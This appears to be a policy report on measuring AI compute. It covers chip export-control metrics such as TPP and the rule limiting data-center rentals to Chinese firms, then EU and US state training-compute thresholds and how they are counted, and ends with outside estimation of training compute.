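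The score is called total processing performance, or TPP. Its definition is in entry 3A090 of the US list of controlled goods, and in the terms used so far it is

TPP = peak throughput in teraFLOP/s × bit length of the operation

The official formula counts multiply-accumulate steps (one multiplication and one addition each) and doubles the count to match how vendors count operations. Both integer and floating-point arithmetic count. If a chip multiplies numbers of different lengths, such as 4-bit parameters and 8-bit inputs, the formula uses the longer bit length.

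For a chip that supports several formats, the exporter calculates a TPP for each and uses the highest. If a chip contains several processing units, the exporter adds their scores together. Speeds that rely on sparsity don't count. The H100's dense FP8 rating of 1,979 teraFLOP/s gives a TPP of 1,979 × 8, or 15,832, and its sparse rating would double that.

| Chip | BF16 speed × 16 | FP8 speed × 8 | FP4 speed × 4 | TPP |
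|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | none | none | 4,992 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2,368 | none | 2,368 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 15,832 | none | 15,832 |
| B200 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| B300 | 40,000 | 40,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 64,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The B200 and B300 scores use Nvidia's ratings for its 72-chip racks. The slightly lower ratings for its eight-chip boards would give 36,000 and 54,000.

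Multiplying by bit length removes most of the growth in ratings that came from narrower formats. Between the V100 and Rubin, the top data-sheet rating rose 400-fold, but TPP rose only 70-fold, from 2,000 to 140,000. The correction is exact when a chip doubles its speed each time the bit length halves, as the B200 does. The B300 triples its speed between FP8 and FP4, so its TPP is 50% higher than the B200's, although the two chips have the same BF16 rating. A developer who trains in BF16 gets no benefit from the higher TPP.

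TPP discounts 4-bit operations too heavily for developers who can train in FP4. It counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, but Nvidia's training experiments suggest that a 4-bit operation is worth at least three quarters of an operation in the format it replaces. A B200 that did 85% of its operations in FP4 could train a model up to 2.8 times as fast as it could in BF16, and its TPP would be the same.

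### How the limits changed as new chips met them

The first version of the rule, from October 2022, restricted chips that had both a speed multiplied by bit length of at least 4,800 and a total link speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s). The A100 met both thresholds, with 4,992 and 600 GB/s.

Nvidia then made versions for China that failed the second test. The A800 had the A100's arithmetic speed but links of 400 GB/s. The H800 matched the H100's arithmetic speed in the formats used for AI, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 900.

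Slower links make it harder to train on many chips, but developers can partly work around them. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose links are less than half as fast as those of unrestricted H100s, at about the same MFU that Meta reported for Llama 3.1 405B on H100s. The comparison is loose, because Meta had to coordinate up to eight times as many chips and DeepSeek designed its software around the slow links. Still, the slower links clearly reduced DeepSeek's training speed by less than half.

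The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed this gap in October 2023. The bureau, known as BIS, is the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls. It dropped the link test and sorted chips into two categories, partly to simplify calculations that companies had found too complex. It also added a second measure:

performance density = TPP / die area in square millimeters

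The die is the piece of silicon that holds the chip's circuits. Only silicon with modern, three-dimensional transistors counts toward the area, so a vendor can't lower the density by adding cheap silicon of an older type. For data-center chips, the 2023 limits were:

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | 4,800 or more | any |
| Higher | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
| Lower | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 |
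| Lower | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to 5.92 |

The density threshold makes it harder for vendors to avoid the rule by splitting a restricted chip into smaller ones. The A100's die measures 826 square millimeters, which gives it a density of 6.0. If Nvidia had cut the design into three equal chips, each would have had a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, but its density would still have been 6.0, which would have kept it in the higher category. Cutting the design into four would have reduced each chip's TPP to 1,248, below every TPP limit, but buyers would have had to connect four times as many chips to match the original's TPP.

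Exporters could ship some of the less powerful chips without a license if they notified BIS and the government raised no objection within 25 days. License applications for sales to China faced a presumption of denial.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368, just below the lower category's limit of 2,400. Its density of about 2.9 was also below the limit of 3.2, so neither test for that category applied. The 2023 limits did not cover memory bandwidth. The H20 has more of it than the H100, so it writes answers faster for small groups of users.

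In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia said the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or link speed. The government thus restored a limit on link speed and added one on memory bandwidth, but it did so through a notice to a company rather than a published formula.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) added a published limit on memory bandwidth in January 2026. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. The bandwidth figure includes memory inside and outside the chip's package. Vendors must count memory that a chip reaches through its links to other hardware toward either memory bandwidth or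 link speed.

The bureau named two chips that qualify, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900 and a memory bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s, so the limits appear to have been set just above its ratings. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, 6.7 times the H20's. The measure had become more complete, but the limit had become much looser. A chip with nearly nine times the H20's arithmetic speed and 1.6 times its memory bandwidth would qualify, although one with the H20's arithmetic speed and twice its memory bandwidth would not.

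The 2026 policy does not limit link speed, but applicants must report it, along with memory capacity and power consumption. The policy also caps exports of a chip to China at half of US shipments of the same chip, measured by total TPP. Since every unit of a given chip has the same TPP, this in practice limits the number of chips.

### A limit for data centers

Until November 2026, a company that could not buy a restricted chip could still rent one. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* (2026) reports that exporters have needed a license since November 2023 to ship advanced chips to any company headquartered in China, even at a site in another country, and that BIS confirmed this in May 2026. But the requirement covered only shipments. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS had concluded in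 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export. A data center operator in a third country could therefore buy the chips and rent them to Chinese customers.

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule's text, quoted in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026), mentions training in particular.

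According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter needs a license if it knows that covered chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 in total TPP. The limit applies worldwide and covers resales and transfers as well as the first export.

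Dividing 12,000,000 by each chip's TPP gives the number of chips at the limit. The last column shows how many FLOP those chips could perform in 90 days of BF16 training at 40% utilization. For the H100, the total is 758 chips × 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7.78 million seconds × 0.4.

| Chip | Chips at the limit | Combined BF16 rating | BF16 training in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 758 | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
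| B200 | 300 | 7.5 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| B300 | 200 | 5.0 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Rubin | 86 | 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP |

A Chinese company that trains in BF16 would do better to rent B200s than B300s or Rubin chips, because the newer chips' higher low-precision speed counts toward the limit but doesn't speed up BF16 training. If 85% of operations were in FP4 and utilization stayed the same, the 90-day totals would rise to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP for B200s and 5.3 × 10^24 for B300s.

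Utilization matters even more. Reflection's Beam run averaged about 12% of its B300s' rated speed over its whole duration. At that rate, 200 B300s would perform only about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in 90 days. The same limit therefore allows anything from about 5 × 10^23 to 6.4 × 10^24 FLOP, depending on the chip, the number format and utilization.

At DeepSeek's pace, 758 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in about five months. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take them more than four and a half years, and a run the size of Grok 4's would take more than 50 years. The limit therefore allows training a strong model of late 2024 but rules out the largest recent runs at a single site.

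A limit on total processing performance (TPP) does not limit how long a customer may use the chips, because TPP measures speed. At 40% utilization, 758 H100s running for a year would perform 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

Customers might also spread their work over several sites. The limit applies to a single data center or to "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a unified whole. Eight separate sites, each with 758 H100s, could together perform 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. If a developer used DiLoCo to train one model across all eight, the result would match an ordinary run of about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the lost quality.

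Regulators might well consider those sites linked, since they would be training the same model. But the license requirement depends on what the exporter knows, and low-communication training needs only ordinary network connections. If the customer rented from eight unrelated companies, those companies might not know about one another.

The limit also covers inference. At the speed LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-R1, 758 H100s would generate about 180 billion tokens a day if other chips processed the prompts. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to train models in China and run inference overseas. It also reports SemiAnalysis' estimate that chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts had reached China despite the restrictions, and no limit on rented computing power would affect those chips.

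Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or face restrictions on future exports. Exporters also need licenses to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which the US considers likely routes for diversion. Many US-owned buyers in these countries are exempt. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reported that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures.

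The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have divided the world into tiers with different access to chips, also added up TPP across chips. Faegre Drinker (2025) describes an exception that would have allowed each buyer up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips a year, or about 1,700 H100s. Buyers could have accumulated chips year after year under that exception, whereas the 2026 limit applies to the total that a data center provides. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, and the November 2026 rule formally repealed most of it.

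### Speed limits without bit length

A US executive order from October 2023 required reports on large computing clusters, regardless of who their customers were. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the order covered clusters with more than 10^20 operations per second and networking of more than 100 gigabits per second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

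At 40% utilization, a cluster of that size could perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. In BF16, it would have a TPP of 1.6 billion, about 130 times the 2026 limit for data centers. Under the order, the government would have learned where the largest training runs could take place, while the 2026 rule is meant to keep much smaller amounts of computing power from particular customers.

The order did not adjust for number format, so the number of chips needed to reach 10^20 depended on which rating an operator used. An operator would need about 101,000 H100s in BF16, 51,000 in FP8, or 6,700 B300s in FP4. With TPP, the H100 count would be the same in BF16 and FP8. The order's networking condition did exclude large collections of poorly connected chips, which a TPP total would count in full.

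Some proposed international agreements would also limit speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and notes that a limit can be set in FLOP, FLOP/s or TPP. Two would restrict a chip's FLOP/s and number formats. Five would restrict bandwidth or communication delays, the kind of limit that the US dropped from its chip rule in 2023.

A worldwide limit on speed works only if inspectors can find every site that exceeds it. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites reliably detect data centers above 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100s) but may miss smaller ones. By the arithmetic above, 10,000 H100s could perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, about nine times what training DeepSeek-V3 took. A site at the 12,000,000 TPP limit would be one-thirteenth that size and hard to tell from an ordinary building.

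Other records help only partly. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the first part of an agreement to become unworkable as the limit falls. Monitoring known sites and tracking new chips from the factory remain workable at lower limits, because a handful of companies make nearly all advanced chips and their key components.

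### What officials can check before a sale

The main advantage of rated speed is that officials can establish it before anyone uses the chip. It is public, the same for every unit, and independent of the buyer's plans or records. Under the January 2026 policy, an independent US laboratory must test a sample from every shipment to China and confirm the chips' TPP, memory bandwidth, link speed and memory capacity.

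Rules based on operations performed have no comparable check. Ansari finds that governments rely on developers' self-reported compute figures and that none has an independent technical way to verify them. The H100 already contains counters that track its operations, but its makers designed them for finding faults, and the chip's operator can access them through the firmware. Ansari cites estimates that secure metering would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely enough.

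The November 2026 rule has less of this advantage. A chip's TPP stays fixed after the sale, but the number of chips a data center rents to Chinese companies can change daily. Officials therefore need both the chip's rating and the operator's customer records, including who ultimately owns each customer.

Rated speed is also useful as an upper limit. No chip can sustain more dense arithmetic than its hardware allows, so low utilization only makes a limit stricter in practice. Rated speed is therefore safer for a regulator to use than for a forecaster, who needs to know how much work a chip will probably do. But it can rank chips wrongly for a particular job, as it did with the H20, and vendors have repeatedly designed products to exploit whichever property the formula left out. A limit on rated speed also becomes less strict as algorithms improve, because the same 758 H100s can then train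 a more capable model.

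## Rules that count the operations used in training

The EU and three US states regulate AI models according to how many operations went into training them. The EU's threshold is 10^25 operations, and California, New York and Illinois use 10^26. The thresholds don't depend on chip ratings, so a company that trains slowly on old hardware has the same duties as one that uses the newest hardware if their models receive the same number of operations.

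### The thresholds in force

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones, and therefore poses systemic risk, if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. Any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company is based, must evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from cyberattacks. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

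A developer can contest the presumption, but the duties apply while the Commission considers the case. The Commission will not accept the argument that safeguards have removed the risk. It can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, the official text as of July 27, 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 operations after that month's amendments to the Act. The Commission can change the threshold through secondary legislation. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to doing so, although experts and EU governments had urged an update.

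The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Anyone who trains or starts to train one must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Only these larger developers face civil penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

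New York's law originally covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026). Lawmakers then adopted California's version, which has no cost test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Pozza, Scott and White note that developers must disclose an incident within 72 hours, and that a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write further rules.

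Illinois followed in July 2026 with the same definition of a frontier model. The main addition, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| Law | Threshold | Who has the main duties | Start | Who can change the number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | any company offering the model in the EU | August 2025, fines from August 2026 | European Commission |
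| California SB 53 | 10^26 | developers with revenue above $500 million | signed September 2025 | state legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | same | enforcement from January 2027 | state legislature |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10^26 | same | January 2027, audits from January 2028 | state legislature |

The US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, also required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

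Llama 3.1 405B, at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is above the EU's threshold but below the states', which is ten times higher. DeepSeek-V3, at 3.3 × 10^24, is below both, and Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10^26, is above both.

### Why idle chips don't affect a correct count

Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The job takes five times as long if the chips run at 10% of their rated speed instead of 50%, but the number of operations is the same, so the model is above the EU threshold either way.

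Utilization matters only when someone estimates the operation count from the hardware. For Beam's pretraining, assuming the usual 40% utilization would give 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU threshold, but the run used 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers count either way. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. The method based on the model's architecture is

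training compute = number of full passes × operations per full pass

where a full pass is one forward pass and one backward pass. For large dense language models, the Commission accepts the rule of six operations per parameter per token. The hardware method is

training compute = number of chips × seconds of use × peak throughput × utilization

If the number of chips changes during the run, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results.

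The hardware formula is only as accurate as its last term, which the guidelines call "GPU utilisation" but don't define. This term should be model FLOPs utilisation (MFU), not the percentage that dashboards label "GPU utilisation". The formula must also use the same peak throughput that the developer used to calculate the MFU. If either is wrong, the result can be off by a factor of two or more.

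One of the Commission's own examples suggests how large the error can be. For a language model with 1 billion parameters that used 370,000 H100 hours, the Commission assumes 50% utilization and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. By the six-operations rule, that much compute would train the model on 108 trillion tokens, three times the 36 trillion in the next-largest example. More likely, utilization was much lower than 50% or some of the hours went to other work. With 36 trillion tokens, utilization would have been about 16%.

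The architecture method can undercount operations when texts are long. The Commission says the six-operations rule suits dense models whose parameters far outnumber one twelfth of the tokens in the input, a condition every large language model meets even with an input of a million tokens. Kaplan and colleagues, whom the Commission cites for the rule, instead compared the length of the text with the model's width, which is the comparison that matters. By their formula, the rule misses half the operations when a text has 12 times as many tokens as the model's width, or about 96,000 tokens for a width of about 8,000. How To Scale Your Model makes slightly different assumptions and puts that point at about 64,000. Developers who do much of their training on such long texts would need to count the operations in each pass.

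### The permitted error and the deadline

Developers may use any method if, in their best judgment, the estimate is accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty. A developer could therefore estimate 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith for a model that took 1.04 × 10^25. If an estimate is above about 7.7 × 10^24, the true value could exceed the threshold.

The Commission expects developers to make a first estimate of training compute before the main pretraining run begins, because they have to reserve chips in advance and so know roughly how much they will use. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, they must notify the Commission within two weeks. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how the developer reached it. If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can itself designate the model and impose a fine.

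A developer whose estimate is below the threshold must keep counting, because the Commission treats all the developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release. Pretraining Nemotron 3 Ultra took about 6.6 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of reinforcement learning and other training would bring a model with that much pretraining to the threshold.

When a different company modifies the model, it takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could thus use 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to modify the model, more than the threshold for a new model, without meeting this criterion. If the company can't find out or estimate the original training compute of a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP.

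California's law has no such fraction. A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on the model, so the law does not cover a small company that adjusts someone else's frontier model.

### What goes into the total

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The US statutes are much shorter. California and Illinois include the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications", but give no counting method or permitted error.

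| Computation | EU guidelines | California and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | counts | counts |
| Generating private synthetic data | counts, even if discarded | not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is public | does not count | not mentioned |
| Training a model that scores answers | does not count | not mentioned |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | does not count | not mentioned |
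| Failed experiments | do not count | not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | do not count | not mentioned |
| Repeating calculations to save memory | does not count | not mentioned |

Synthetic data is text or other material that a model generates for training. The Commission gives the example of a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10. The operations used to generate all 100 count, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. Generating a token takes 2 operations per parameter and training on it takes 6. If the samples are equally long and the same model generates them and trains on them, each training token takes 20 operations per parameter to produce, because ten tokens are generated for each one kept, and 6 to train on. The six-operations rule would leave out more than three quarters of the total.

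The guidelines don't discuss reinforcement learning in this much detail. A model's attempts at tasks are private data that it generates for its own training, so the passage on synthetic data seems to cover them, including the attempts the developer throws away. The Commission exempts the compute for training a reward model, which scores the attempts, but doesn't mention the compute for running it. That compute should probably count under the general rule, since the scores directly shape the training.

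These choices can decide whether a model is covered. Beam's reinforcement learning used about 10,500 chips for four weeks. If those chips had the same rating as the pretraining chips, they could have performed 5.7 × 10^25 FLOP at full utilization. Pretraining took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an average utilization of 12% during reinforcement learning would bring Beam to the EU threshold. Reflection published no utilization for this stage. About 80% of the chips were generating answers, so excluding generation would lower the total considerably.

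*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares threshold rules and finds that none attaches duties to inference. The EU's method does count some inference, though. The operations a model uses to write an answer count if the answer is for use in training, but not if the same answer is for a customer. The guidelines leave open what happens when a developer later trains on answers first written for customers.

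### Discarded runs and restarts

Developers often abandon training runs. The Commission counts the compute from these runs if it directly improved the final model, but not if it only taught the staff something. A failed experiment doesn't count even if it leads to a better method. If the developer keeps the parameters from an earlier run and continues training from them, the compute that produced those parameters counts. When a developer merges several models into one, the training compute of all of them counts.

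When a hardware failure crashes a training run, the run loses some steps and has to repeat them. The lost steps don't affect the finished model, so under the general rule they shouldn't count. A developer who multiplies the model's parameters by the tokens in the finished run leaves them out automatically. A developer who uses the hardware method has to exclude them, for example by multiplying the average MFU by the goodput.

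The states' wording is less clear. California counts computing "for the original training run", which could include steps that the chips performed and then lost. For a run with 92% goodput, the rate Beam reached in its last stretch, counting those steps would raise the total by at most about 9%. That would matter only for a model already close to 10^26 operations.

### A repeated forward pass

Recalculated activations can make a larger difference. Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 26.7 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, this takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass to save memory, they perform eight operations per parameter per token instead of six, and the total rises to 1.07 × 10^26 FLOP.

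In the EU, the company would report 8 × 10^25 operations, because the guidelines exempt this repeated work. The model is far above the EU threshold either way. In California, New York and Illinois, the company's duties could depend on whether the repeated work counts, because training the model required fewer than 10^26 operations but the chips performed more than that.

California's definition refers to the "quantity of computing power" used to train the model, which fits the higher number at least as well as the lower one. The lower number makes more sense as policy, because with higher-memory chips the company could have trained the same model, with the same risks, without the repeated work. Nvidia's partial recalculation method adds only about 2%, which would give 8.2 × 10^25 operations.

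The dispute could affect any model that takes between 7.5 × 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP by the standard formula. To be safe, a company with a model in that range could comply as if the model were covered. Otherwise it would have to rely on its own reading of the statute, or limit its use of the memory-saving method enough to stay below the threshold under both ways of counting.

### Four bits count as much as 32

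The Commission counts all operations equally, so an FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one, which has eight times as many bits. If the EU instead weighted operations by bit length, as US export rules do, and counted a 16-bit operation as one, the total for a model trained with 85% of its operations in FP4 and the rest in BF16 would fall to about 36% of its current value. Nemotron 3 Ultra's total would drop from 6.6 × 10^24 to about 2.4 × 10^24.

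Counting all operations equally fits the experiments better than weighting them by bits. Based on the losses that Nvidia and others measured, an operation in FP4 training is worth perhaps three quarters or more of one in the format it replaces, but weighting by bits would count it as a quarter of a BF16 operation. Weighting would also reward developers for switching to FP4, since they could train a nearly equal model while reporting about a third as much compute.

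As a side effect of the equal rule, a company that moves from BF16 to FP4 reaches a threshold sooner, because it can perform up to 2.8 times as many operations on the same chips in the same time. This is reasonable, since most of those extra operations improve the model.

EU law is less clear about integer arithmetic. Article 51 refers only to floating-point operations, but some chips can also multiply 8-bit or 4-bit integers. Read literally, the Act would not count training done in integers. The Commission says to count "all operations" equally, which suggests that it would reject this reading. The state laws avoid the problem by naming both integer and floating-point operations.

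### Who can check a declared count

Every threshold depends first on the developer's own figure for training operations. In the EU, the Commission's AI Office can demand information, evaluate a model and order a company to withdraw it from the market. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Companies whose models pose systemic risk received additional questions.

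An inspector with access to the model could count its parameters. The number of training tokens is harder to establish, because it appears only in the developer's logs and cannot be determined exactly from the finished model. The inspector would also need records of reinforcement learning and discarded synthetic data.

The independent audits in Illinois may not help much in verifying the operation count. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives auditors access to the materials they reasonably need to check whether the developer has followed the rules on risk management and disclosure, but it does not specifically require them to verify the count. Only a large frontier developer has to hire an auditor, so a company that wrongly puts its model below 10^26 operations would not have to hire one unless another of its models was above the threshold.

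California relies on its attorney general to bring cases and protects certain employees who report violations. The state's Department of Technology reviews the definitions each year and must consider whether outsiders can verify them.

Cloud companies' records offer another check. In an April 2026 review of 20 hardware-based methods, Ansari rates these records as ready to use because providers already log chip types, chip-hours and network use for billing. The records do not cover chips that developers own, and no system combines the records of different providers.

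Chip-hours can prove that a model is below a threshold. Reaching a threshold of 10^25 FLOP on H100s running at their full FP8 rating would take 1.4 million chip-hours. If complete records showed fewer hours than that, and no other chips were used, the model could not have reached the threshold, whatever the utilization.

It is much harder to prove that a model is above a compute threshold. Suppose records show 10,000 H100s running for 90 days, and the developer declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips could have performed 7.7 × 10^25 in BF16, so the declared figure implies a utilization of 12%. That is low, but utilization over Beam's whole pretraining run was only 13%. At 40%, the same chips would have performed 3.1 × 10^25, three times the threshold of 10^25. The records alone can't show whether the developer used the chips inefficiently or deliberately underreported the total.

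Software can also help identify which customers are training models. According to Ansari, classifiers that use power, network and memory measurements have recognized AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who disguise their work. Accuracy also falls when a customer splits training among several providers. Power meters can reveal a large site today, but distinguishing AI training from a climate simulation requires other evidence. No published study reports how often power meters produce false alarms.

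Counting operations securely on the chip still needs years of development. One design would scatter thousands of small security circuits across a chip, each of which would stop working when its permitted amount of computation ran out. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up less than 1% of an H100. Another design would put a separate processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the chip, though its effect on speed is unknown. Ansari cites an assessment that found no working prototypes of such mechanisms. The cheapest option is to adapt the counters that chips already contain, but Ansari considers it the weakest against someone determined to cheat.

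Even a perfect counter would overstate the number the EU asks for, because it would record repeated forward passes, steps lost in crashes, safety tests and answers written for customers along with the training that counts. An inspector would still need the developer's logs to separate them. In the example of the repeated forward pass, the counter would read 1.07 × 10^26 for a model whose correct EU figure is 8 × 10^25.

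## Estimating and forecasting training compute from outside

Leading developers usually keep the compute of their training runs secret, so outsiders have to estimate it without the logs that an inspector could demand. Epoch AI does this for a public database of more than 3,700 models. Its documentation, *Estimation*, describes counting operations from a model's parameters and training tokens as the preferred method, because it requires no guess about utilization. This method works for Llama 3.1 405B because Meta published both numbers, but outsiders have neither number for most closed models.

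### Chips, costs and test scores

The next best evidence is the number of chips and how long they ran. OpenAI reported that its 2020 image model ImageGPT took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100 chip. It gave no number format or utilization, so Epoch AI assumed a 16-bit format, in which the V100's rating is 125 teraFLOP/s, and a utilization of 30%:

2,500 days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

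An outsider without chip records can estimate training compute from what the run cost. If a run cost $30 million and an H100 rented for $2 an hour (an assumed price), it used 15 million chip-hours. In BF16 at 40% utilization, that is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI used this method, with a cloud company's rental price, to estimate that the French model Mistral Large took 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

Developers rarely give exact costs. Willison (2025) reported Anthropic's statement that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. From comments like this, Epoch AI could only estimate the model's training compute at between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP.

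When even the cost is secret, Epoch AI estimates a model's training compute from its test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then finds the compute at which the curve reaches the score of the model in question, and takes the median over all the tests. Epoch checked the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating their compute from the rest. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For the Chinese model Qwen-2.5 72B, which took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, wrongly placing it above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

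Test scores become a worse guide to training compute as algorithms improve. A newer model can reach the same score with less compute, so the old curve overestimates how much it used. For this reason, Epoch AI did not apply the method to Gemini 2.0 Pro, which came out after the models Epoch had estimated from scores. Epoch also leaves out reasoning models, which use extra compute while answering.

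Epoch AI gives each estimate in its database a confidence label that corresponds to a 90% range. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of 31. A speculative estimate of 10^26 FLOP therefore has a range of about 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP, which is roughly from DeepSeek-V3's training compute to six times Grok 4's.

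### Which unknown matters most

Suppose news reports say that a developer trained a model at a site with about 50,000 H100s. The table lists invented but plausible ranges for what an outsider wouldn't know. Each factor is the top of its range divided by the bottom.

| Unknown | Range | Factor | Share of combined uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of the site used for the run | 25% to 100% | 4 | 48% |
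| Duration | 60 to 150 days | 2.5 | 21% |
| Chips at the site | 35,000 to 70,000 | 2 | 12% |
| Number format | BF16 or FP8 | 2 | 12% |
| Utilization | 30% to 50% | 1.7 | 7% |

The lowest value in every row gives 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP and the highest gives 9.0 × 10^26, a factor of 67. But the errors are unlikely to all point the same way. If each range covers 90% of the possibilities and the errors are independent, they combine as

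(log of combined factor)² = sum of (log of each factor)²

The combined factor is then 7.4, and the 90% range runs from 4 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with a middle estimate of 1.1 × 10^26. The outsider could be fairly sure that the model is above the EU's threshold but couldn't tell whether it is above the 10^26 threshold in the US state laws. Learning the exact utilization would lower the combined factor only to 6.9, while learning how much of the site the run used would lower it to 4.2.

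Utilization adds more uncertainty if its real range is wider than assumed. Epoch AI gives 30% to 50% as typical for large runs, but Reflection's Beam used 13% of its chips' rated speed over its whole pretraining run. With a range of 13% to 50%, the compute estimate could vary by a factor of 3.8, nearly as much as it varies with the share of the site used.

Utilization also depends on the number format, because the same run has a lower utilization when measured against a higher rating, as DeepSeek-V3's did. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) accounts for this by treating 50% of the 16-bit rating and 25% of the 8-bit rating as the same speed. The format can matter more when less is known about a run. For MedBERT, a medical model whose developers reported one week of training on one V100 but not the format, Epoch AI puts the possible error at a factor of 4.

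### Counting other chips as H100s

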